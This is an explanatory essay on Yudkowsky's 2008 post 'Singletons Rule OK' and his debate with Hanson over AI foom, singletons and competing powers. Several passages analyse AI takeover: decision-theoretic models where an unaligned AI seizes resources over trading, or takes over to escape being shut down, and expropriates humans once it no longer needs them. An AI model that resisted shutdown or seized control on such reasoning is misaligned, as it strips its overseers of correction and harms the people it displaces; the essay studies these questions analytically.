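# "Singletons Rule OK": Yudkowsky's case for a singleton over a future of competing powers

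## What is a singleton, and what were Hanson and Yudkowsky disputing?

*Singletons Rule OK* is an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published on 30 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. That November and December, the two argued on the blog about the future of artificial intelligence, and above all about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought this likely and Hanson did not. In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a world with one highest decision-maker, a "singleton", could be good, and that a future of rival powers with nothing above them would be much worse.

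Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller also wrote guest posts, and Shulman's contributions did much to provoke the quarrel that led to the essay.

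### One agency at the top

In set theory a singleton is a set with one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can at least prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

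Bostrom's term covers more than a world government or a dictator. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody else was strong enough to thwart. Some of his cases have no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another, those who have stayed out do better by joining, and eventually everyone may join. If the code is detailed enough to make the whole world act in a coordinated way towards goals, that world is a singleton by Bostrom's definition. A singleton doesn't have to be oppressive or even noticeable. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave its inhabitants to pursue clashing aims, as citizens of a liberal democracy do.

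Yudkowsky used the word in the same broad sense and gave three examples. One is a superintelligence that has nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and does not share it. Another is a federated world government with its own military. The third is a "galactic operating system" with a root account, the login that gives an administrator unlimited rights over a computer, which an 80% majority of the populace could control. Few people would feel the same way about all three. The superintelligence is what most people fear when they hear the argument. The operating system is closer to a constitution, in which nobody in particular gives orders but nobody can bypass the basic rules.

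A commenter called Russell thought the definition was too broad to be useful. When Shulman pointed out below *Singletons Rule OK* that a widely shared and defended moral code was one of Bostrom's own examples, Russell answered that in that case we already live in a singleton, and that nobody would object to keeping it. His complaint is fair against loose uses of the word, but Bostrom's two powers exclude the present world. Today's norms do not stop states from arming against each other, and no agency can prevent every threat to its own supremacy. For Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Examples include arms races and a race to settle space that uses up resources nobody owns.

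By this definition, a singleton could be "good, bad, or neutral", as Bostrom wrote. He said the major risk was that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. He also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

### Foom, ems and Friendly AI

In the debate, "foom" meant a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself. Hanson summarised the case for it, as he understood it, roughly as follows. A machine can rewrite its own source code and redesign its own hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself gets better at that work as it gets smarter, so its growth speeds up. Whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it started. So with a large enough advantage in growth rate, a single computer could go in a few days from less than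 human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

Yudkowsky's own version emphasised feedback. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly with time (dx/dt = c). If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially (dx/dt = cx). In his view, human science had so far resembled the first case, because scientists improved their tools and theories but not the brains they used to do it. An AI that redesigned itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky expected progress to stay flat below some threshold of ability and to accelerate rapidly above it, which he called "foom".

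Hanson's doubts came from economic history. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse in 1968. In 1962 Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which looks like an early attempt at the same loop. He understood what computers could do better than almost anyone, but he still lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Such insights also spread to others. He thought humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy what humans knew, while farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them.

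Hanson said the scenario he understood best began with an "em" (short for emulation), a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer, rather than with a hand-written AI. He expected many projects to compete to build one, with the leader perhaps no more than a year ahead. The winners might become fantastically rich, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once had, but he didn't expect much more than that. Shulman disagreed, because ems can be copied. A project could scan a few brilliant and loyal engineers, run millions of copies at high speed, and set them to work on making better ems. A state that did this first could extend its control over the planet and become a singleton. Shulman also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology in private hands.

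Hanson said that this sounded like a "crazy paranoid" rant, and wrote an example of one, warning that an enemy wholly bent on annihilating "us" must never be allowed the smallest advantage. Shulman replied that an unstable arms race towards a decisive technology leaves two ways out, treaties backed by inspection or trust in the motives of whoever is ahead. He preferred treaties, and said he had not called peace impossible.

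Yudkowsky coined the phrase "Friendly AI", which he defines in *Friendly AI* as an advanced AI successfully aligned with some idealised version of humane values. An "unFriendly" AI has other aims, and the stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. "Friendly" was the usual term in 2008, but researchers have mostly said "AI alignment" since around 2015, according to the Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*.

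In mid-November Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. His first draft called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected at once. He wrote that Friendliness concerns what a mind ultimately values and how it finally behaves, and that a mind more powerful than any other can be quite Friendly if it does not "run around killing people or telling them what to do". Hanson apologised and changed the sentence. "Singletons Rule OK" later relied on the same distinction between holding the top position and abusing it.

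### "Total Tech Wars"

Yudkowsky set off the dispute with a post on 27 November that imagined a race between states. Nanotechnology is already mature, and one state gets working ems a day before the others. The ems run at ten thousand times human speed, so an hour gives them about a year to work on themselves. They use it to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, and the next hour gives them about ten years. The leading state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a trick that makes ems run ten times faster.

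Yudkowsky said he did not believe in this future and thought it a wrong turn, but he wanted to make a point about stability. In the ordinary economy, a laboratory with a 50% better battery still needs factories, suppliers and time. A group whose machines can build their own factories and whose researchers are software does not have to wait for anyone else, so it can use a small lead to make the next improvement right away.

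Hanson quoted that scenario two days later, together with some of Shulman's remarks, at the start of a post called "Total Tech Wars". He begins with the uncontroversial point that every new technology disrupts society. It usually benefits society overall, but some people gain more than others and a few lose, so anyone can describe any technology as a conflict between winners and losers.

Any conflict can also look like a total war to the people in it. If you believe that the other side is committed to complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that every gain of theirs is your loss, you will conclude that you must never cooperate with them and must allow little dissent or luxury at home. Hanson wrote that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", because a group that acts on the belief forces its rivals to act on it too. There need not be any shooting,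 since a side may spend years building up its resources and convert them into weapons only at the end. The two ideas together describe a total tech war, in which each side races for the technology, shares nothing and tolerates little argument about how to proceed.

Hanson called brain emulation the largest technological disruption he could foresee that was more likely than not to happen. He thought emulations ("ems") would displace human workers gradually if scanning and brain models were ready well before computers were cheap. But he granted his opponents that one group could suddenly gain enormous wealth if a modelling breakthrough came last, when computers already cost far less than human wages. If that group believed itself at war, it might turn the breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage.

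But all of this follows from the size of the change and the belief in war, and neither is specific to ems. Hanson argued that unless every big technology produces total war, anyone who fears one over ems has to explain why ems are different. Most conflicts in modern societies, he said, take place within systems of peace and property, where a firm that wins a market seldom does others much harm by spending its profits. He would much rather see firms seek profits from ems and let themselves depend on each other, each expecting the rest to do the same. He also thought people were biased towards expecting war, and cited a "vast graveyard" of wasteful government projects that officials had justified by the need to win some technological race. He warned that careless talk of total war could help bring one about.

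This is a convincing warning about self-fulfilling beliefs. It shows that belief alone can cause a ruinous race, but it does not rule out a technology that would give one group dominance whatever anyone expected. Hanson did not claim that it did, and he put the burden of proof on the people who said AI was such a technology.

### Smooth ground, slopes and cliffs

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the phrase "total tech war" was far too combative. He used "winner take all" instead, which he said doesn't imply destructive combat. More importantly, he thought the outcome depended on how the technology is built up, whatever attitude people take to it. He described three possible landscapes.

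On smooth ground, nobody comes to dominate even if the competitors keep every discovery to themselves. On a steep slope, the outcome depends on secrecy. A project that keeps its advances secret pulls ahead because its gains compound. (As an invented example, if two projects start level and one improves by 2% a day and the other by 1%, the faster is about thirty-six times as capable after a year.) If the projects share, each relies mostly on the others' discoveries, and the leader controls too little of the progress to dominate. Where the landscape has cliffs, sharing does not prevent domination. Even if the competitors share everything they know up to some date, whoever makes the next discovery could still take over the world. One of them could also leave the pact and keep its own work secret while still reading what the others publish.

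Yudkowsky argued that self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only on the steep slope, where the outcome depends on whether competitors share, and so on what they expect of each other. On smooth ground nobody can take over the world by hoarding, and at a cliff openness doesn't prevent a takeover. He thought that nanotechnology was probably a steep slope and that AI was a cliff.

It seems to me that this answers only part of Hanson's worry.

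Yudkowsky and Hanson were considering different self-fulfilling prophecies. Yudkowsky was asking when belief could bring about one party's dominance, while Hanson was asking when it could bring about a war. Rivals can ruin each other fighting for dominance even when none of them could have achieved it.

Two days earlier, in a comment he called a "quickie preview", Yudkowsky had sketched some reasons for putting AI among the cliffs. He argued that improvements in AI feed back into further improvements more strongly than improvements in nanotechnology do. Single insights probably matter more, so the gaps between projects are likely to be larger. Projects built on different designs have less to trade with each other, and nobody can install an AI's improvements in a human brain. Even if many unFriendly AIs advanced in step and traded freely, they might reach a settlement among themselves that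 left humanity out. These reasons are of the right kind because they concern the technology rather than anyone's beliefs about it, but at that stage he had offered little evidence for them.

Hanson wrote that anyone who claimed AI was far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needed "a damn good additional argument". He allowed that there might be one based on the shape of the landscape, but he had not seen it yet. He also rejected the distinction between winner-take-all and total war, saying that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winners shoot you or starve you to death.

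Yudkowsky took up that last remark the next day. He asked whether, if the cliffs are real and some project could become a singleton, everyone else would have to fare as badly as the losers of a total war.

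## What does the post argue, and how did Hanson reply?

Yudkowsky answered no, and he spent most of "Singletons Rule OK" trying to show why. He said he didn't understand why Hanson recoiled from winner-take-all scenarios, and asked whether Hanson had a "line of retreat", a plan made in advance for what he would do if such a scenario proved true. Yudkowsky thought that without one, Hanson would have to accept that everything of value was doomed before he could accept the evidence about AI.

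The essay is informal, but its argument can go into numbered steps:

1. A technology is winner-take-all if, other things being equal, it tends to give one local group the option of becoming a singleton. Whether a technology has this property is a question of fact, and the answer tells nobody how to use the option.
2. A superintelligence without humane values that comes upon this option, and has not already bound itself by a treaty, will take all resources, including the atoms in human bodies.
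3. Some possible minds could hold the same option and would not kill people, starve them, reprogram them or tell them how to live.
4. So (from 1 to 3) a winner-take-all technology need not end in catastrophe. That depends on what the winner values.
5. Where many powers can attack each other and nothing stands above them, they spend heavily on defence, race to use up resources that nobody owns, and leave private cruelty unchecked.
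6. So (from 5) any satisfactory future needs a singleton, or at least some stable rules that hold everywhere.
7. If no mind can improve itself fast enough to take over, there is another route. Uploads (another word for ems) could set up a constitutional operating system under majority vote, before their descendants start to race.

Hanson did not think the definition helped much. He had wanted Yudkowsky to place AI on a continuum with familiar technologies, and had suggested comparing transitions by how much each one widens the range of possible outcomes. If "winner-take-all" now meant having the option of becoming a singleton, he replied, they needed other words for the features of a technology that produce that option. He was still waiting for arguments that AI has those features. This is fair, since a definition can't show that anything fits it.

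### Ten against a thousand

Yudkowsky had given numbers for the second step the day before, in a comment under "Total Tech Wars". In his example, an unFriendly AI with a decisive first-mover advantage can share its technology and trade, which is worth 10 "utilons" (units of whatever it values), or take over the universe, which is worth 1,000. He asked whether Hanson agreed that it would take over, or whether this was true but forbidden to say. Hanson answered that he was forbidding nothing. If an unfriendly AI was by definition one that saw itself in a total war, of course it would fight, but Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". In the post, Yudkowsky gave examples of AIs that only maximise paperclips or sort pebbles, and repeated the payoffs as a "straightforward decision-theoretic choice".

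The choice is straightforward because the attempt cannot fail. Suppose instead that a takeover succeeds with probability p, and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. The attempt is then worth 1,000p on average, which beats trade whenever p is above 1%. Now suppose that failure is worse than nothing and costs the AI L utilons. Takeover beats trade only if

1,000p − L(1 − p) > 10, that is, if p > (10 + L)/(1,000 + L).

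With L at 100, the AI needs a 10% chance of success. With L at 1,000 it needs slightly more than 50%, and with L at 10,000, about 91%. A better trade also raises the threshold. If trade is worth 500 and failure brings no extra loss, the AI needs a 50% chance. For a pure paperclip maximiser the original 1% may be about right, since it can't do worse than no paperclips. The higher thresholds apply to an AI that has a lot to gain from trade or that ranks some outcomes as worse than getting nothing.

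Yudkowsky stipulated a decisive advantage, so for his AI p is close to 1 and takeover is the better choice on any of these figures. But that conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for an AI with a modest lead, and much of his disagreement with Hanson was about whether leads would be modest.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, doesn't fix the payoffs of cooperation and takeover but derives them from the AI's patience and its risk of being switched off. The AI earns a reward r each period, and values a reward one period later at a fraction γ of the same reward now. As long as it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability q per period. Cooperation is then worth r/(1 − γ(1 − q)), and takeover is worth γr/(1 − γ) minus a one-off cost C. With γ = 0.99 and q = 1%, cooperation is worth about 50 periods of reward and takeover 99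 before the cost, so the AI gains by taking over if the cost is below about 49. With γ = 0.9, it would lose slightly even if takeover were free. So the hundredfold gap that Yudkowsky assumed depends on the AI's patience and shutdown risk, and a short-sighted AI may have no gap at all. But Saklakov, too, assumes that takeover never fails.

Even if the AI took power, it might not take everything. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc that people own. If people can credibly punish theft, it trades. If it is too strong to punish and has no rivals, it compares seizing everything now with taxing people forever, since people who have lost everything produce less afterwards. For example, if seizure brings 100 units at once and 10 in each later period, while taxation brings 40 every period, taxing is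 at least as good for the AI when it values a unit next period at two thirds or more of a unit today. Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose sanctions, they can't flee to a rival AI, and the AI is short-sighted.

Patience can therefore lead an AI either to fight or to hold back. In Saklakov's model, a patient AI fights because it has a long future to protect from the off switch. In Thompson's, patience restrains an AI that can no longer be punished, because the AI also wants next year's zinc. But this restraint lasts only while people are worth more to the AI alive and working than cleared away. If its own machines could get more zinc from the same land and energy, its income would rise after the seizure, and taxing people would never be the better choice. Thompson answers that, because of comparative advantage, the AI may do better to leave mundane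 work to people and save its own effort for harder problems. That gives it a reason to want their labour, but less clearly a reason to let them keep the land and energy they live on.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models this loss of dependence. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only while it needs what they supply, or while they can do damage that is large compared with what it produces. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people could match their old standard of living with a tenth of the resources. Once the AI no longer needs people, it will agree to leave them that tenth only if a breakdown in bargaining would deprive it of more than a tenth of its maximum output. The more an AI produces, the smaller the share of its output that the same damage represents.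 Mohseni assumes, and does not prove, that people lose both kinds of leverage as AI improves, but they have already lost both with the AI Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky's second step holds for that AI, but is much less secure for one that still needs people or could lose a fight with them.

### A singleton, or only some rules?

Hanson largely accepted that a powerful mind might be benign. He did not assume that Friendliness was impossible, though he couldn't be sure without a clearer idea of what it meant. He also agreed it was "not obvious" that people would reject a singleton if they could choose its kind. Yudkowsky felt much more strongly, calling the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He wrote that Hanson seemed to feel about singletons the way he himself felt about "¬singletons" (not-singletons).

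Yudkowsky argued that rivals who can all attack each other must spend "negentropy", the usable energy that every physical process runs down, on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they also race to burn the cosmic commons, an outcome Hanson himself had modelled. And some of them may do terrible things that nobody else can stop.

To illustrate the last point, Yudkowsky imagines a septillion (10²⁴) captive minds running on a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star and powered by it. Its owner, a mind descended from a serial killer, can defend it against every rescuer. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that if minds can run on computers, a ban on slavery or child abuse is a ban on certain uses of computing power. Such a ban can succeed only if there is some way to stop people from using their own machines in those ways, wherever the machines are.

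This argument supports a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests. Yudkowsky concludes that a satisfactory outcome requires, "if not a singleton, the existence of certain stable global properties". A ban on torture would have to hold everywhere, but a world could enforce one, and even a rule for dividing up unowned stars, without a single agency that imposes the ban or decides everything else.

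The commenter Russell proposed a way to get it without one. If a hundred concerned neighbours point Nicoll-Dyson lasers (weapons that focus the output of a whole star) at the torturer, they can make him an offer he can't refuse. Shulman doubted that the neighbours would bother. Punishing someone for what he does to strangers is costly, and evolution would favour replicators that did not pay the cost. Russell answered that the punishers could seize some of the offender's resources, so punishment might pay for itself. He also thought settlers might have too few generations to evolve such indifference, because the number of doublings needed to fill all the stars within reach is small. (With 10²² stars it is about 73.)

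Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know. "Tortured souls are not detectable from surface albedo", he wrote, meaning that nobody can tell what is running inside a structure from the light it reflects. Russell replied that a healthy society could produce verifiable accounts of how its resources were being used, and that anyone building a solar system full of prisoners would need subcontractors. This is a reasonable answer, but it concedes a good deal, because neighbours who audit each other's computing, agree on what is forbidden and reliably punish offenders have built one of Yudkowsky's stable global properties. That property need not amount to a singleton, since a single prohibition would not coordinate the world as closely as Bostrom requires of a shared moral code. Russell's reply is therefore an objection to the claim that only a singleton will do, but also an example of how the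 weaker conclusion might come true.

Hanson later argued that Yudkowsky overestimated how much selfish agents would have to spend on keeping order. Yudkowsky had suggested that an economy of truly selfish humans would collapse or need vastly more policing. Hanson replied that economists understand well enough how selfish creatures cooperate, and that the extra policing would be moderate. Yudkowsky said he had meant selfish beings with limited human attention. He thought AIs could watch all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code, and he feared they would have "no trouble coordinating" against people.

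That answer is hard to reconcile with the fifth step of the post. If AIs coordinate so easily, they could also agree not to waste their resources on weapons and races. Yudkowsky can reply that AIs which coordinated that thoroughly would amount to a singleton, and by Bostrom's definition they might. But then the waste he described results from failed coordination, and he needs a reason to expect coordination to fail among minds he thinks are good at it.

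Yudkowsky's own proposal for uploads has a similar gap. He offered the constitutional operating system as a fallback in case AI could not take off quickly, so he wanted some form of singleton whether or not he was right about foom. But he gave the proposal one sentence, hedged with "or something like that", and did not explain how rival groups of uploads would agree to a common root account.

### Is a plan to take over the world an act of war?

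Hanson first answered the question about a line of retreat by saying that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to make himself win, or failing that, those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky compared this to a theist who, asked how he would live if there were no God, says he would try to ignore the void in his heart. He thought both answers still assumed that the unwelcome claim must lead to disaster. Yudkowsky said that if he came to think a rapid takeoff impossible, he would turn to enhancing human intelligence, uploading or slower forms of AI. He thought Hanson should likewise ask how to avoid a total war if large local jumps in ability were possible, and that even regulation to slow AI down would be a better answer.

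On Yudkowsky's assumptions, Hanson then wrote, "I might well join your coalition". He still thought that a project telling the world its AI will take over sounds like a declaration of total war, even if the project plans for the AI not to favour its makers.

Yudkowsky applied Hanson's definition of total war to himself. He granted that surrender to the world was unacceptable. But he didn't think all his dealings with the world were zero-sum, he cooperated with it every time he shopped at a supermarket, and he was happy to have both dissent and luxury. He said the Friendly AI project had "yet to stab a single person in the throat". Hanson was not very interested in the term "total war". He asked whether a human who steps on an ant is waging total war, and said it might well seem so to the ant. He was mainly concerned with what happens if the human has underestimated the ant. In a world where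 new AIs can't easily take over, he said, projects that announce a takeover could still provoke "serious and harmful conflict".

Yudkowsky was right that the project did not fit the definition, but Hanson's worry doesn't depend on whether it did. A government that hears of the plan must decide what to do without knowing whether the AI will be Friendly, or whether its makers can make it so. In Saklakov's model, if an AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, and people know it, there is no stable peace, because they will try to shut it down first. Peace becomes possible if the AI would lose by fighting, as a Friendly AI would by its own values. But Saklakov assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, and a promise from the programmers does not give outsiders that knowledge. Bostrom had noted in 2005 that trying to create a singleton by force can be harmful and risky when opponents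 are strong, and so can trying to prevent one.

The argument resumed in December, when Hanson described Yudkowsky's vision as a team of geniuses making "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky replied on 11 December in "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions without the arguments for them. He said the programmers must not write their own values into the AI, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. The AI should instead work out what values humanity as a whole would hold after full reflection, and rewrite itself to follow whatever had the most coherent support. He personally hoped for a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish, but he said he was not entitled to program that in either.

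Hanson answered that a wish for everyone's considered values to prevail is still one person's wish, and that many people would not be grateful for the attempt to fulfill it but would see it as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie fairly should not be equated with someone who seizes all of it, even though both act on their values. This answers the charge of selfishness well, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks he had no right to divide the pie.

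### Reaction times and the ring of power

On the day Yudkowsky published "Singletons Rule OK", Hanson published "Stuck In Throat", a summary of what he could and could not accept. He agreed that if an AI much smarter than people could take over the world, and if nobody could stop others from trying to build one, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with a Friendly one. He found the speed hardest to believe. Doubling in ability in an hour would be far faster than earlier growth rates and far faster than most AI researchers he had talked to expected. He thought the trouble came from this timescale "being so much shorter than team lead times and reaction times". He also wondered whether the AI's creators could slow it near human level to see what it wanted, and whether fast ems might watch it.

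An AI's speed matters here only relative to everyone else. An AI that takes a week to outgrow the world is dangerous if its rivals are a year behind and need a month to notice, but less so if they are a day behind. On 10 December Hanson estimated that the required growth was about sixty doublings in roughly a week, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky thought that was wrong except perhaps at the very end. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology, with more growth after that. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

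Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". By this point the disagreement was much narrower. A slow foom gives one project supremacy only if others fail to see it or fail to act, so Yudkowsky's argument now relied partly on secrecy where it had earlier relied on speed. James Miller had suggested under the original post that the two were also talking about different periods. Hanson might be right that no group would dominate in the early years of ems, and Yudkowsky might be right about what came later.

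In their last exchange, Yudkowsky and Hanson set probability aside. In "Not Taking Over the World", on 15 December, Yudkowsky supposed that someone had given Hanson unlimited power and asked what Hanson would do with it "so as to not take over the world". He argued that doing nothing is also a choice, since it leaves the sick and the poor as they are, and that a person with unlimited power can't justify anything as necessary, such as crushing enemies or watching for rebels.

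Hanson replied by imagining a ring of power on a pedestal among a dozen people. If they could not make a deal and someone was about to grab the ring, he would take it himself if he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him first. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and take advice. Yudkowsky called this something of an evasion, since he had asked what Hanson would do with a ring he already held. Hanson recommended "no sudden moves" when pressed on what advice he would give if another economist, Tyler Cowen, had the ring. He saw little point in working out more advice for a problem that seemed so unlikely.

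He also said he did not object to Yudkowsky's plans for the ring, and he approved of someone working on them even if the chance of needing them was small. He objected only that people who overestimated that chance would neglect other important futures. He made the same complaint about global warming, which he thought was real and worth attention.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how likely it was that one project could get so far ahead, and how much harm people would do by expecting it. Their fundamental values do not seem to have clashed, since Hanson would join the coalition if the assumptions held, would take the ring if the alternative was worse, and did not rule out a singleton of the right sort.

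Shulman suspected that their values differed somewhat, and that Hanson might care more about the total amount of satisfaction in the future and Yudkowsky more about the average. He also argued that anyone unsure about morality should lean towards a singleton, because it can dissolve itself, while nobody can recall a wave of replicators once it has started. A bad singleton, however, might refuse to do so. Hanson replied that he had not been trying to state a moral position. But he was clearly less worried than Yudkowsky about a future of many competing powers and about later generations with values unlike ours, and their agreement about the ring does not settle how bad such a future would be.

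## Would competition waste most of the future's value?

When Yudkowsky warned that rivals would burn the cosmic commons, he was using Hanson's own phrase to argue against him. Ten years earlier, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) had modelled settlers who race each other through space. Hanson wanted to know whether space could look empty and full of unused resources, as it does, even if a wave of alien settlers had once passed through.

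### The race for empty stars

In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

G = R / (C × A).

R is the amount of resources the colony has gathered by launch, minus what it used for the launch site. C is the amount needed to make one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. A colony that waits longer has more resources for seeds but loses time. Faster or tougher seeds take more resources to make, and fewer seeds survive a longer flight.

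Suppose the settlers at the front could multiply, so that G was above 1. Some could launch slightly earlier or fly slightly further. Their numbers would grow more slowly, but they would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This can continue until there is no surplus left to trade for speed. A stable front therefore moves at the highest average speed at which G is still 1, and on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another. Much of the surplus may go into armour. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root, so a million seeds that are twice as tough can replace a trillion plain ones.

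Hanson assumed that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. He thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. His argument also requires that the settlers' values differ enough for them to try different strategies, and that the race last enough generations to weed out the slower strategies.

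Here is an invented example of that weeding out. A colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds, of which one survives. Another lineage matches the front's speed but spends 1% of its resources on art, leisure or anything else that doesn't help it spread. It launches 990 seeds, so on average 0.99 survive. After 10 generations this lineage has about 90% of the numbers it would otherwise have had, after 100 generations 37%, and after 1,000 generations 0.004%. In general, a lineage that diverts a fraction d of its resources for g generations keeps (1 − d)^g of its numbers, which is close to e^(−dg) when d is small. A lineage therefore loses little if the diversion is tiny, or if it is modest and the race is short.

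The number of generations depends on how far each seed flies. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across. Seeds that hop ten light-years at a time need 10,000 generations to cross it, but seeds that hop 1,000 light-years need only 100.

Hanson compared the outcome to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His settlers take only what supports fast growth, and collecting most of a star's light may be too slow for them. Hanson allowed that slower waves might come later for what remained. He gave no estimate of the share the race itself would destroy, and it could be very small. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. If settlers took 100,000 years to cross the galaxy and wasted all its starlight in the meantime, they would waste about one part in 100,000 of the total.

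### Life behind the frontier

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a book chapter about our descendants in a million years, describes how such settlers might live. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of those descendants. Settlers at the front would spend very little on luxuries and ignore what happened to an oasis after their seeds had left, though he thought they could find value and happiness in their lives. He neither praised this future nor warned against it. "I can imagine better worlds and worse worlds", he wrote, and whether this one repelled him had to depend on the realistic alternatives.

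The chapter also contains a qualification that matters a good deal to Yudkowsky's claim. If every colony spent everything on the race, the regions behind the front would hold little but failed seeds and abandoned colonies. But a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if colonies that have already fallen far behind occasionally hold back a little of their resources. The few settlers who stay put could develop their own oasis and then repopulate the neighbourhood, turning such regions "from dead and empty to lively and full". Since most of settled space eventually lies far behind the front, most places could be full of life even if the race were as grim as Hanson described.

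The life that stayed behind might not be a kind that anyone today would value. Hanson thought selection acted only weakly on the choice to stay, so the habits of those who stayed could be fairly arbitrary.

Shulman made a stronger reply in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives and one that wants only to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second if it puts off creating happy lives until it has reached the furthest galaxies it can. Its probes have to carry instructions for what to do when expansion ends, but these add almost nothing to the information that any self-copying probe needs. Shulman suggested they might slow the probes by a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, the first civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is far less than the differences due to luck.

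In an infinite universe, even that handicap would eventually decide the race. But because space is expanding, only a finite part of the universe is reachable, and there is less reason to burn resources for speed as the unclaimed galaxies run out.

Hanson accepted that the plan could work for settlers who first compete as hard as everyone else and use an oasis only when it is too far behind to affect the competition, but he said this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. His answer is persuasive if the probes can copy their goals faithfully for billions of years, but less so if the colonists keep learning and revising their aims on the way.

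### The cost of speed and the cost of defence

The physics of fast travel also limits the waste. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, supposes that a civilisation builds probes from a fraction f of its available mass and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The probes then travel at a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Converting half the mass gives 87% of light speed, converting 90% gives 99.5%, and converting 99% gives 99.995%. Near the limit, a settler who burns far more gets hardly any more speed. Collisions with dust and gas set further limits.

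Small differences in speed can still decide a long race. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed improvement of about one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. But the total resources needed for speed remain small compared with what there is to win. Settlers could use the mass and energy of one solar system to send 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes, roughly the mass of a large asteroid, to each of ten billion stars in the galaxy at about 96% of light speed. Sandberg's settlers can also fly much further in one hop than Hanson's, so selection has fewer generations to act on.

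In Sandberg's race, if two groups have the same technology and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources can send faster probes to every target and take everything. A group with fewer resources can still win by settling nearby stars first. In one example, the leader reaches a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. The slower group would take 361 years to go straight there, but can arrive in 214 years if it gathers resources along the way. But the leader could have done the same. Competition between unequal settlers may therefore end with one owner, so it is an unreliable way to avoid a singleton.

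None of this includes the resources lost to fighting. Hanson assumed in 2008 that a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. Sandberg assumed that nobody would try to seize a claimed star, because its owner could destroy the resources first. Both assumptions are plausible, but Hanson left open that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with few resources, without capturing it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Against the Empire* (2008), expected an arms race to sharply reduce the resources a civilisation has for its real goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), says he is wary of how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours the defender.

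Rivals may also overspend before anyone owns the star. Sandberg points out that when both sides have reached the speed limit, each may send extra probes as "lottery tickets". Economists often model such contests by making each rival's chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals for a galaxy would then each spend a quarter of what it is worth, so half its value would be gone before anyone settled it. With ten rivals, the loss would be 90%. These figures assume that more spending always improves a rival's chance, which may be false if probes are reliable and take few resources to build. But they show that a race could be very wasteful even though speed takes few resources.

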